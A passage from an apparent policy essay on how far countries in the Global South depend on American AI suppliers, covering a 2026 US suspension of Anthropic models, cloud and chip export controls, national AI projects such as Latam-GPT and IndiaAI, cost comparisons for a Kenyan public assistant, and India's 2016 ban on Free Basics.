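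The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Officials had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips to China, according to Just Security, an American law site, but this was the first known use against a particular AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog says it is unsettled whether answering a prompt from abroad counts as an export. Anthropic complied anyway while it argued with officials. A customer in Lagos has even less recourse, because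 the letter goes only to the company and the customer first learns of it when the service stops.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept Kenyan and Indian users from an ability they could still get from China. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and its tests covered only the behaviour in Amazon's report, not everything a jailbroken Fable 5 might do. Undersecretary Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told members of Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global reports.

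On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

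These events show that Washington can withdraw an American model from the whole world without notice. They are much weaker evidence of how much damage a withdrawal does, because the two models had been out for only three days and hardly anyone could have rebuilt a business around them. Every older Claude model kept working, as did OpenAI's and Google's models, so a Nairobi company using a cheap older model would have noticed nothing. In Keohane and Nye's terms, customers of the two withdrawn models were sensitive but not very vulnerable.

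But the government's power does not seem to depend on a model's age. It could just as easily have sent a letter naming every Claude model, and losing access would have done far more harm to a hospital that had relied on Claude for two years than to one that had been trying Fable 5 since Tuesday.

Americans lost access as well, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users, so their loss does little to show that the order was not a form of domination over foreigners. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. Once AI companies can check nationality quickly, a similar order could cut off everyone except Americans. American organisations were already the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

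The order also did not distinguish between rich and poor countries or between former empires and former colonies. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign AI* that the British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5. This fits the premise about loss of self-rule well, since a foreign government's decision took effect in Britain overnight, but it fits the premise about colonial history badly, since Britain was itself a colonial power.

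### India asks for a promise

India was Anthropic's second-largest market, and revenue there had doubled since October 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument yet*. On 11 June, the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services announced it would train 50,000 employees on Claude.

The Next Web described that deal as in limbo. Analysts who spoke to Business Today (2026) expected no immediate harm, because most such projects were still moving from trials to everyday use and the big Indian IT companies worked with several suppliers. TCS, for example, also had partnerships with OpenAI and France's Mistral. But one analyst thought that in the longer term, a company with staff in many countries might not be able to give them all the same model. An Indian firm that writes software for American clients with teams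 in both countries could have this problem.

The political reaction was much stronger than the commercial damage. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys who now invests in technology companies, called for a public AI fund of 50,000 crore rupees a year, about $5 billion. That is nearly five times the entire budget the government approved for its national AI programme in 2024. Sridhar Vembu of Zoho wanted Indians to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Free Press Journal reports that the government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy.

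Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, which is an investor in Anthropic, replied that talent and access to compute matter more than money. Most of these people had held similar views before June, so their reactions are poor evidence that the suspension changed anyone's mind, but it did give advocates of Indian models a well-known example.

Indian officials asked Washington for an assurance. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, went there later in June for a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make chip and mineral supplies more secure. India had joined the group in February but was not spared. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," Krishnan told reporters, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI Technologies*.

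Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off, Backs Innovation Over Regulation* reports that Krishnan, an Indian official, left a private meeting believing that access, once given, "will not be cut off". This is his own account, and his American counterpart, Jacob Helberg, spoke publicly only of a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing models. Krishnan does not seem to be relying on this assurance, since he also said that a country needs at least three or four trusted suppliers of each technology.

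The wording also leaves a gap because it covers only what India already has. Washington has been moving towards controlling who receives new models. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The framework for these decisions was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

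Late access could do more harm than a short suspension. If a leading company releases a better model every six months and Indian firms get each one three months after American firms, the Indian firms are a version behind half the time, even though nobody has broken a promise to them. This would matter little to a shopkeeper in Nairobi who uses an AI assistant, but a good deal to India's software exporters, who compete with American programmers for the same contracts.

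### A refinery without email

Cloud suspensions have a longer history, including a well-documented case in India. Nayara Energy owns about 8 percent of India's oil-refining capacity and about 7 percent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian state oil company Rosneft holds 49.13 percent of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara over the war in Ukraine, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company.

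Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara's employees lost Outlook email and Teams, and that the company turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for a temporary replacement. Nayara complained that it could not access its own data, although it had fully paid for its licences. It went to the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing.

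No American official ordered this suspension. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required it and blamed Microsoft's own interpretation of the European sanctions. Microsoft does a lot of business in Europe and has to obey the law there. An Indian company that buys from an American one may therefore also be subject to decisions made in Brussels, so "dependence on America" describes the risk slightly too narrowly.

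Losing email probably hurt Nayara less than its other problems did. The refinery cut its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. A hospital or bank that kept its records on the same cloud would have suffered much more from losing access to them for ten days.

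It is hard to tell why Microsoft restored Nayara's service. Nayara credited the court, while Microsoft mentioned its talks with the European Union about keeping the service going, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The judge never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off the service, because Nayara withdrew its petition, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The court left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

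Still, India had advantages that most countries lack. Microsoft has a subsidiary there that a Delhi judge can summon, thousands of employees and a large business to protect. A fuel company in Malawi would probably have had to sue abroad.

### Chip licences for Brazil and Southeast Asia

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and since November 2023 it has applied the restrictions to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends American controls to many more buyers.

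One part concerns data centres anywhere in the world that rent out computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Above a certain threshold, the data centre needs a licence for its chips. The threshold given by Morrison Foerster is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than a fifth of what India's government offered Sarvam. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. A Kenyan company would therefore need Washington's permission to rent American chips to Chinese customers on a large scale, which makes it harder to earn money from both powers.

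The other part requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. It exempts buyers that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, if the seller reports the shipment. If Microsoft and a Brazilian cloud company both built data centres in São Paulo, only the Brazilian company would need a licence for its chips.

A licence requirement can cost a company money even if the licence is granted. Suppose the Brazilian company orders 1,000 chips that it could rent out for $2 an hour each, around the clock. A six-month wait for the licence would cost it about $8.8 million in lost rent, and its American neighbour could sign up the customers in the meantime. Banks would also charge more to finance chips that might never arrive.

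The government's reason for the rule is that buyers may divert chips to China. This is a real problem, given the share of smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate for China. American prosecutors can also reach an American parent company more easily, which gives officials some reason to trust it more. But under the rule, even a Brazilian bank with an impeccable record must apply for a licence, just as a smuggler's front company must.

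Brazil's place on the list is the hardest to understand. The rule does not explain it, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), which suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, plans to use a large data centre there.

The list does not follow colonial history. It includes Singapore, which is richer per head than the United States, and Thailand, which no European power ever ruled, but omits most former colonies in Africa. The rule helps those African countries in one respect, because it also abolishes the unenforced Biden plan, which would have set up licensing tiers for the whole world. But the commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion could face new licence requirements and import restrictions.

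The exemption for American companies is stronger evidence for the premise about foreign control than anything that happened in June, because it gives foreign owners a legal advantage over local owners in the local owners' own country. It is unclear whether this will hold back many local companies, since the rule is only a few weeks old and nobody has published figures on refusals. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

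### What a cut-off costs the supplier

The usual reply to these fears is that America would be foolish to do this often, since customers who lose a service once will look for another supplier. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton business school's AI lab, made this argument to Nolan in June, saying that acting alone might give the United States more leverage in the short term but push allies to depend less on American AI later. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that by October the suspension was increasing Europe's demand for its own AI.

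The companies have reason to avoid cut-offs. Anthropic apologised to its customers and worked to get the order lifted, and Bove noted that the company's plan to sell shares faced the risk of another shutdown. The sale still succeeded five months later, so investors presumably did not expect many customers to leave for good.

The problem with the reply is that the Commerce officials who order a cut-off lose no revenue when Anthropic disables a model or Nvidia loses a sale. The outcry over Fable 5 did not deter Washington from further controls, as the November rule came five months later. That rule does protect American sales to some extent, because Nvidia can still ship freely to American-owned data centres in the five countries. Local cloud companies therefore bear most of the lost business, and Nvidia loses very little.

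Customers also need alternative suppliers. India could shift some work to Chinese or European models, and American companies would be sorry to lose its business. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a workshop held five days after the June order, suggests that countries can deter a cut-off if they control something the supplier needs, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. But a threat to withhold them may work only once, because the supplier will then look for other sources. American threats also lose force as customers find alternatives. The memo could not identify what leverage states without such assets would have.

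Uganda is one of those states, and gaining bargaining power might not help it much. The June order concerned a jailbreak, not a quarrel with any customer country, so no government could have prevented it by threatening to take its business elsewhere. A small country is more likely to be hurt by an order that has nothing to do with it than by one aimed at it, so a tested fallback would protect it better than bargaining power would.

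## Do national AI projects reduce dependence?

A small country can get a fallback by building or adopting AI that it controls. Governments use the term sovereign AI for publicly backed attempts to gain control over some of the compute, models or data a country relies on. How much safer these efforts make a country depends on what it controls as a result. A ministry that keeps a copy of an American model on its own servers can't lose it overnight, even if every chip in those servers comes from Nvidia. If the ministry instead runs ChatGPT in a national data centre, it knows where its data is, but OpenAI can still withdraw the model.

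### 184 projects in 67 countries

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which CNAS updated in August 2026, includes only projects that have a stated national purpose and involve real investment in AI computers, models or data. Its methodology memo also requires a government document, such as a contract or signed agreement, and a material contribution, which can be money, land, tax relief or computing time. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. CNAS leaves out the United States, China and contracts that merely buy access to a commercial model, such as ChatGPT for civil servants. The index therefore covers governments that are trying to depend less on others.

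By June 2026 CNAS had found 184 national AI projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023. Ten countries joined in the first half of 2026, all of them low- or middle-income, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay. Forty percent of the countries have only one project.

More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, according to CNAS, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. Of the roughly 63 model projects, 25 disclose which model they started from, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama. Another 21 trained a model from scratch.

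These counts measure dependence on foreign technology better than they measure foreign control. CNAS counts a company as a partner if a project can't do without its technology, even if the company has no say in how the project runs. The counts also miss partners that governments don't disclose. About half of the projects added since January name no foreign partner, but a data centre in Accra, for example, would still need foreign chips, so Nvidia's true share is probably above 45 percent.

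The money figures are the least reliable. CNAS combines announced plans with money already spent, and warns that the total does not show how much governments have spent. It lists a budget of $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which Oracle runs on just over 4,000 Nvidia chips. At $50,000 a chip, the hardware would cost about $200 million. The $3.54 billion matches the budget of the emirate's entire digital-government programme.

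CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves dependence on American technology from one layer to another. That is correct, but moving from a rented model to owned chips replaces the risk of suddenly losing access with the risk of slowly falling behind. This is a big improvement for a hospital, but hardly any for a country that wants to compete with the best models, because falling behind was already its problem. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asks governments to judge such "partial sovereignty" on its merits instead of treating independence as all or nothing.

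### Companies that sell sovereignty

Nvidia earns roughly $30 billion a year, about 14 percent of its revenue, from sovereign AI, according to the Stanford HAI brief *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's main sovereign AI product is the "AI factory", a complete computing centre, including chips, networks and software, which a buyer can sometimes install in 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found such projects in 25 countries. Nvidia often works with a local telecoms company, such as Telconet in Ecuador. The buyer gets computers on its own soil, but switching later to a rival such as AMD would mean rewriting a lot of code.

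Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell "sovereign" clouds that give the customer varying degrees of control. In the simplest version, the American company still runs the cloud but keeps the data in the customer's country. Microsoft also lets customers hold their own encryption keys so that it can't read their files, but it could still close their accounts. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that such an order is possible. Meinhardt and colleagues mention no similar promise to Africa or Latin America.

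A local company can also run the cloud using Google's or Microsoft's technology, as two French ventures do. This makes it harder for American courts to demand the data. The strictest version, such as the system that the Malaysian company DNeX operates, has no connection to the provider's network. It should keep working after a cut-off, at least until it needs updates or spare parts.

OpenAI's national partnerships give countries access to its models but not ownership. By June 2026 it had 18 of them, six only for education. A partner can get ChatGPT adapted to its language and, in some cases, run on computers in its own country, but it can't inspect or keep the model. A country short of money may provide data instead, as Iceland did. OpenAI also shelved a large data-centre project in Britain on its own initiative, so a partner can lose a project without any order from Washington.

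Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products usually change the form of dependence on the American companies and sometimes deepen it. Stanford HAI receives funding from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the brief's four authors advises Google, so none of them had an obvious reason to be this critical. But they worked mainly from public announcements, which are better evidence of what companies are marketing than of what is running.

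### Latam-GPT

In February 2026 Chile launched Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, coordinates the work of about 60 institutions in 15 countries. The project cost about $550,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities*. CENIA paid roughly $300,000 and the regional development bank CAF paid $250,000. The total probably excludes much of the partners' work collecting text.

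CENIA did not start from nothing. It took Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on about 300 billion tokens, mostly Spanish and Portuguese. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for one pass through the data at six operations per parameter per token:

*6 × 70 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations*

Adapting Meta's model by training it on about 300 billion more tokens would take about 87,500 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which would cost $175,000 at $2 an hour. Meta trained the original on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many. This is why governments with small budgets adapt other people's models.

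CENIA published LatamGPT's weights on 1 June 2026 without any test results. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, a post by the language-model researcher vgaraujov, compares the model with Meta's own version and two smaller, newer models from Google and Alibaba. All the tests were in Spanish, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Qwen3.6 27B (Alibaba) |
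|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: 104,847 questions on Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: 500 questions on the same subject, checked by people | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: general knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT scored about two points higher than the model it came from on regional culture and nearly 16 points lower on general knowledge. The cultural gain is modest even on CHOCLO, which CENIA's own project produced. On Trueque, a gap of 2.6 points over 500 questions could easily be chance. vgaraujov suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material, but can't confirm it without the version from before CENIA's final stage of training. All but one of the tests were run only once. CENIA's full technical report may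 change these conclusions.

*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, on Latin American culture. PatagonIA did no better than medium-sized general models from Mistral and OpenAI.

In the companion post *Local Knowledge at a Price*, vgaraujov argues that the texts and test questions will outlast the model, since any developer can use them to improve any model. This is probably right for a Peruvian who wants ChatGPT to know about Peruvian food. But open data does little for independence, because Google and OpenAI can learn from it too.

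The project has used American clouds throughout. CENIA developed the first version on Amazon's cloud. By October the model ran on Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft had agreed to give $250,000 in credits until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). CENIA can spend those credits only with Microsoft. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reported that later versions would use a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá, due in the first half of 2026. CENIA has also planned a smaller machine of its own, with 24 Nvidia chips, according to its *Resumen ANID* (2026).

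Most of Latin America has little AI hardware. Brazil has about nine-tenths of the region's AI chips, but Germany has 29 times as much capacity as Brazil, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), a report on a regional AI index.

Still, the move from Amazon to Microsoft is the best evidence that Latam-GPT reduces dependence. Because CENIA holds the weights, it could take its model to another provider, which an OpenAI customer can't do. Meta's licence still applies, but it mostly restricts harmful uses and companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

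Few people seem to use Latam-GPT so far. In late July the LatamGPT page on Hugging Face showed 891 downloads, although such counts are unreliable. The Chilean company Digevo planned to use it in customer service for airlines and shops, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). In October TeleSemana wrote that the project had no finished application for businesses or the public yet. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) said that success would depend on governments' willingness to keep investing, and $550,000 is too small a sum to show much about that willingness.

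### India's subsidised chips and Emirati supercomputer

India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. The largest is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Private Indian cloud companies buy most of the chips, and the mission pays up to 40 percent of the rent for approved start-ups, universities and public bodies. Companies had offered more than 38,000 chips by the end of 2025, most of them Nvidia's. The programme has given Sarvam and the state-backed BharatGen project enough computing power to train models in India, which few other governments in the Global South have done.

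Spending has been far slower than the approved five-year budget suggests. The government cut its estimate for the mission from 552 crore rupees to 173 crore for the year to March 2025, and from 2,000 crore to 800 crore for the following year. The revised estimates for these first two years total 973 crore, about 9 percent of the five-year budget. Slow spending isn't always a failure, since the price of a given amount of compute keeps falling.

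India also agreed in February 2026 to host an AI supercomputer that the Emirati state-owned group G42 will deploy with Cerebras, a Californian AI chipmaker. The two governments formalised the deal in May. According to Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026), Emirati money will pay for the machine, the chips will be American, and Indian rules will govern the data, which must stay in India. As of June, the project was still at the planning stage.

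The machine's advertised speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 billion billion operations a second. The 40 computers in India's separate National Supercomputing Mission total 68 petaflops, according to IANS's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The new machine's real advantage is much smaller than the 118-fold gap between these figures, because supercomputer ratings normally measure calculations with long, precise numbers, while AI companies quote speeds for shorter, less precise ones that are good enough for training a model.

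The India-UAE pact, which one headline described as a challenge to the "dominance of American tech giants" (Ghosh 2026), bypasses Nvidia and the hyperscalers, giving India a second source of chips and some bargaining power over price. It gives India much less protection from Washington, because Cerebras, which supplies the chips, has to obey the same export rules as Nvidia. The Emirati company G42 also has strong American ties. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and G42 accounted for 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of that year.

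A machine on Indian soil would keep running after a quarrel, but only as long as Indian engineers could maintain it. Maintaining it could be harder than maintaining Nvidia's chips, which thousands of Indians already know how to use. India would gain most if the contract gave it ownership of the machine, a stock of spare parts and training for its engineers. The terms Joshi describes include none of these.

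### A shared computer in Cape Town

Britain and Canada are paying for one of sub-Saharan Africa's first public AI computing projects. The University of Cape Town announced the African Compute Initiative in March 2026, with a grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million). The university will house the hardware in its own data centre and use OpenStack and Ceph, open-source programs for running a private cloud. It plans to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the third year. CNAS lists the project as still in development, and the type and number of chips are not public.

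Even by a generous estimate, the university's machine would be modest. If half the grant buys servers with eight leading chips each, at $350,000 a server, the university gets six servers, or 48 chips. If 300 users shared them equally, each person would get a little under four hours a day on one chip. A doctoral student could use that time to adapt a small model to isiXhosa, but nobody could train a competitor to ChatGPT on the machine.

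Although Britain governed the Cape for most of the nineteenth century, the project's terms don't give much support to the view that it continues that relationship. The British government doesn't sell the chips, and an African university will control the machine. The project's main weakness is that the next grant depends on foreign budgets. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027, and the servers will need replacing within about five years. If a South African government wanted lasting control, it would have to pay for the replacements from its own budget.

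Cassava Technologies, the company of the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, plans to install thousands of Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria and rent them out. African customers would pay Cassava instead of Amazon, and more of the money might stay on the continent, but some would still go to Nvidia for the chips.

### Three ways to run a national assistant

Suppose Kenya wants a public assistant that answers 10 million questions a month about taxes, clinics and permits in Swahili and English. It could pay for a foreign model through an API, adapt an open-weight model, or train its own. The costs below are based on the 0.9 cents per question from the Nairobi example, a rent of $2 an hour per chip, and the assumption that two servers with eight chips each can handle the load. They exclude staff costs.

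| | Foreign model through an API | Adapted open-weight model | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut it off | The model's owner or the US government, within hours | Nobody at once if Kenya owns the servers; the cloud company if it rents them | Nobody at once if Kenya owns the servers; the cloud company if it rents them |
| Who can see the questions | The model's owner, within the limits of the contract | Kenya, and possibly the cloud company if it rents | Kenya, and possibly the cloud company if it rents |
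| Who sets the price | The model's owner, with rivals holding it down | Sellers of chips, cloud services and electricity | Sellers of chips, cloud services and electricity |
| How capable it is | The best available | Behind the best, and adaptation can make it worse | Usually far behind, but sometimes good at one task |
| Yearly running cost | $1.08 million, or $108,000 with a model at a tenth of the price | About $280,000 | About $280,000 |
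| Training cost | None | A few hundred thousand dollars | Several million dollars or more |

Adapting an existing model gives a country as much control as training its own. The risk of being cut off and the privacy of users' data depend mainly on whose computers the model runs on. A model that Kenya trained itself would be just as exposed on Azure as Latam-GPT is. It would also be easier to switch off than Llama running on Kenyan servers, even though it might feel more sovereign.

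Training from scratch has other advantages, because the developer knows what is in the training data, is not bound by someone else's licence and learns how to build the next version. Switzerland trained its Apertus model this way. Apertus is well behind the leading models, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS. Such a model is well suited to narrow work with confidential documents, but would have much more difficulty as a public assistant that has to answer any question.

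In South Korea, a consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. South Korea also started with far more engineers than Kenya has.

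On price alone, Kenya's best choice today is probably a cheap foreign API, which costs less than half as much as renting two servers. Model prices have also fallen quickly, while servers cost the same however little they are used. But someone abroad can cut off access to the API, or to any model that Kenya runs on a rented American cloud. A sensible ministry could use the API every day and keep an adapted open-weight model on one server of its own, testing it twice a year. If the API were cut off, the ministry would still get answers, though worse ones. A $350,000 server that lasted five years would cost $70,000 a year before electricity. This arrangement is close to what Tanner and colleagues mean by managed interdependence.

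### Whether open weights will keep coming

A country that relies on open-weight models needs developers to keep releasing new ones, because older models become outdated. Latam-GPT's base model dates from 2024, and the 2026 Gemma model beat it by 37 points on general knowledge at less than half the size.

Meta, the source of most of these base models, has become a less dependable supplier, and governments can't count on getting a new Llama. It released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, without releasing the weights.

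Other American companies still give models away, partly for commercial reasons. Nvidia's open Nemotron models help sell its chips, and Google's Gemma models bring developers to its other products. Chinese companies have become the main alternative. According to CNAS, Alibaba's Qwen was almost absent from national projects before 2025 but is now used in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. Kazakhstan built its national model with help from another Chinese company, 01.AI. In Uganda, the Kampala non-profit Sunbird AI used Qwen 3 as the base for Sunflower, a pair of models that handle most of the country's languages.

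Qwen offers some protection from Washington, since no American official can withdraw it. But Chinese law requires public chatbots to follow the government's line, and Qwen's answers about Taiwan or the Tiananmen killings reflect this. Further training can correct some of the bias, but a small team may not find all of it. Alibaba also keeps some of its largest models closed, so it could stop giving the others away.

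The strongest argument for open weights is that switching to another base model is fairly cheap. CENIA could repeat its training on Gemma or Qwen with the texts it already has, and by the same arithmetic the computing would cost less than $175,000 because both models are smaller. A supplier of open weights therefore has much less power over its users than a cloud company that holds a bank's records. The danger is that all the suppliers might stop releasing strong models at once, because doing so had become unprofitable or because governments had decided it was too dangerous. Chinese and American companies could stop in the same year, though that seems unlikely.

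Model size is a more immediate obstacle. Storing a model as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes about 2.8 terabytes of chip memory at one byte per parameter. CENIA's 24 planned chips have a combined 3.4 terabytes, so they could hold one copy and serve a small number of people. If the best open models keep growing, poorer countries will be able to download them but will have to run them on somebody else's cloud.

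### What else the money could buy

Small national AI projects cost little compared with other public spending. Latam-GPT cost less than building a mile of motorway. Even the IndiaAI Mission, if India spent its full five-year budget, would cost only slightly more than the 9,400 crore rupees or so that the central government budgets in one year for its main health-insurance scheme.

The comparison changes if the money could be spent on using AI instead. The checking tool in Penda Health's clinics cost 4 cents a patient in model fees. The $4.2 million that Britain and Canada are spending in Cape Town would cover those fees for 105 million visits. This isn't quite fair to Cape Town, because research there may improve later tools in African languages, and the clinic trial didn't establish that patients recovered more often. But a minister who wants benefits next year should probably pay to use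 AI tools before paying to own them.

If Kenya built a big data centre with 10,000 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networks, and replaced them after five years, the equipment would cost $80 million a year. Electricity for 14 megawatts at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $18 million. The total of $98 million is around 9 percent of the national government's health budget.

The cluster would provide up to 87.6 million chip-hours a year, at $1.12 each if every chip were always busy. Idle time raises the cost of each hour used. Renting abroad costs $2 per chip-hour, so owning the cluster is cheaper only if its chips are busy more than 56 percent of the time. At 30 percent, each hour used would cost $3.73, nearly twice the foreign price.

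Few African countries have enough trained people and AI companies to keep 10,000 chips busy, and selling the spare hours abroad means competing with Amazon. Selling large amounts to Chinese companies would now also require an American licence. A government can still decide that control is worth paying extra for, as it does with an army, but a few dozen chips that keep its tax office and hospitals running through a crisis would give it more control than 10,000 underused ones.

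## Can governments in the Global South set rules for foreign firms?

A government that owns no chips or models can still make laws, and a foreign company that wants customers in the country must decide whether to obey them. If writers on digital colonialism are right that countries are losing self-rule, the company or its home government will usually get its way. Few AI rules are old enough to test this, so better evidence comes from earlier disputes over internet access, payments and social media, mostly with companies that now sell AI.

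### India bans Free Basics

Facebook brought its free service to India in February 2015 with Reliance Communications, a phone company controlled by Mukesh Ambani's brother Anil. Customers could open Facebook, Wikipedia and a few dozen other sites without paying for data, but had to buy data to follow links to other sites. Facebook didn't charge the sites, but it set the conditions for joining, which ruled out video and internet calls, and it ran the traffic through its own servers. Mark Zuckerberg said half of the people who first went online this way paid for the full internet within 30 days.

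In December 2015 India's telecoms regulator, TRAI, asked the public whether phone companies should charge different prices for different content. Facebook invited its Indian users to send TRAI a ready-made message supporting Free Basics. About 1.9 million of the 2.4 million replies came from this campaign, and few of those answered TRAI's question. TRAI complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll".

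On 8 February 2016 India's telecom regulator, TRAI, banned phone companies from charging different data prices for different websites. Most Indians were not yet online, and TRAI feared that phone companies would shape new users' idea of what the internet was. Start-ups left out of a free offer would also have to compete with sites that people could open without paying for data. TRAI considered judging each offer separately, but thought this would be slow and would favour companies with many lawyers.

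The rule applies to phone companies, which need an Indian licence, and does not mention Facebook. Its fine of 50,000 rupees a day (about $740) would have been small for Facebook, but Facebook could not offer Free Basics without a phone company. It withdrew the service from India within days.

Supporters of Free Basics had warned that a ban would keep poor people offline. Seven months after the ban, Mukesh Ambani's Jio entered the market with free data, and by TRAI's figures the average price of a gigabyte fell from 269 rupees in 2014 to about 12 in 2018. Indians got cheap access to the whole internet, but TRAI could not have counted on that, and a ban might have done more harm in a country without a company like Jio. Facebook lost little, since India became its largest market anyway. The rule kept the Indian internet open but did not make India less dependent on American platforms. It also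 covers only the price of data, so it did not stop phone companies from giving away Gemini subscriptions in 2025.

### Public payment rails, American apps

When a customer in Pune pays a tea seller 20 rupees with Google Pay, the app sends her instruction to the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which a non-profit company owned by Indian banks has run since 2016. UPI then has her bank deduct 20 rupees and the seller's bank add them. Google never holds the money, and neither person pays a fee.

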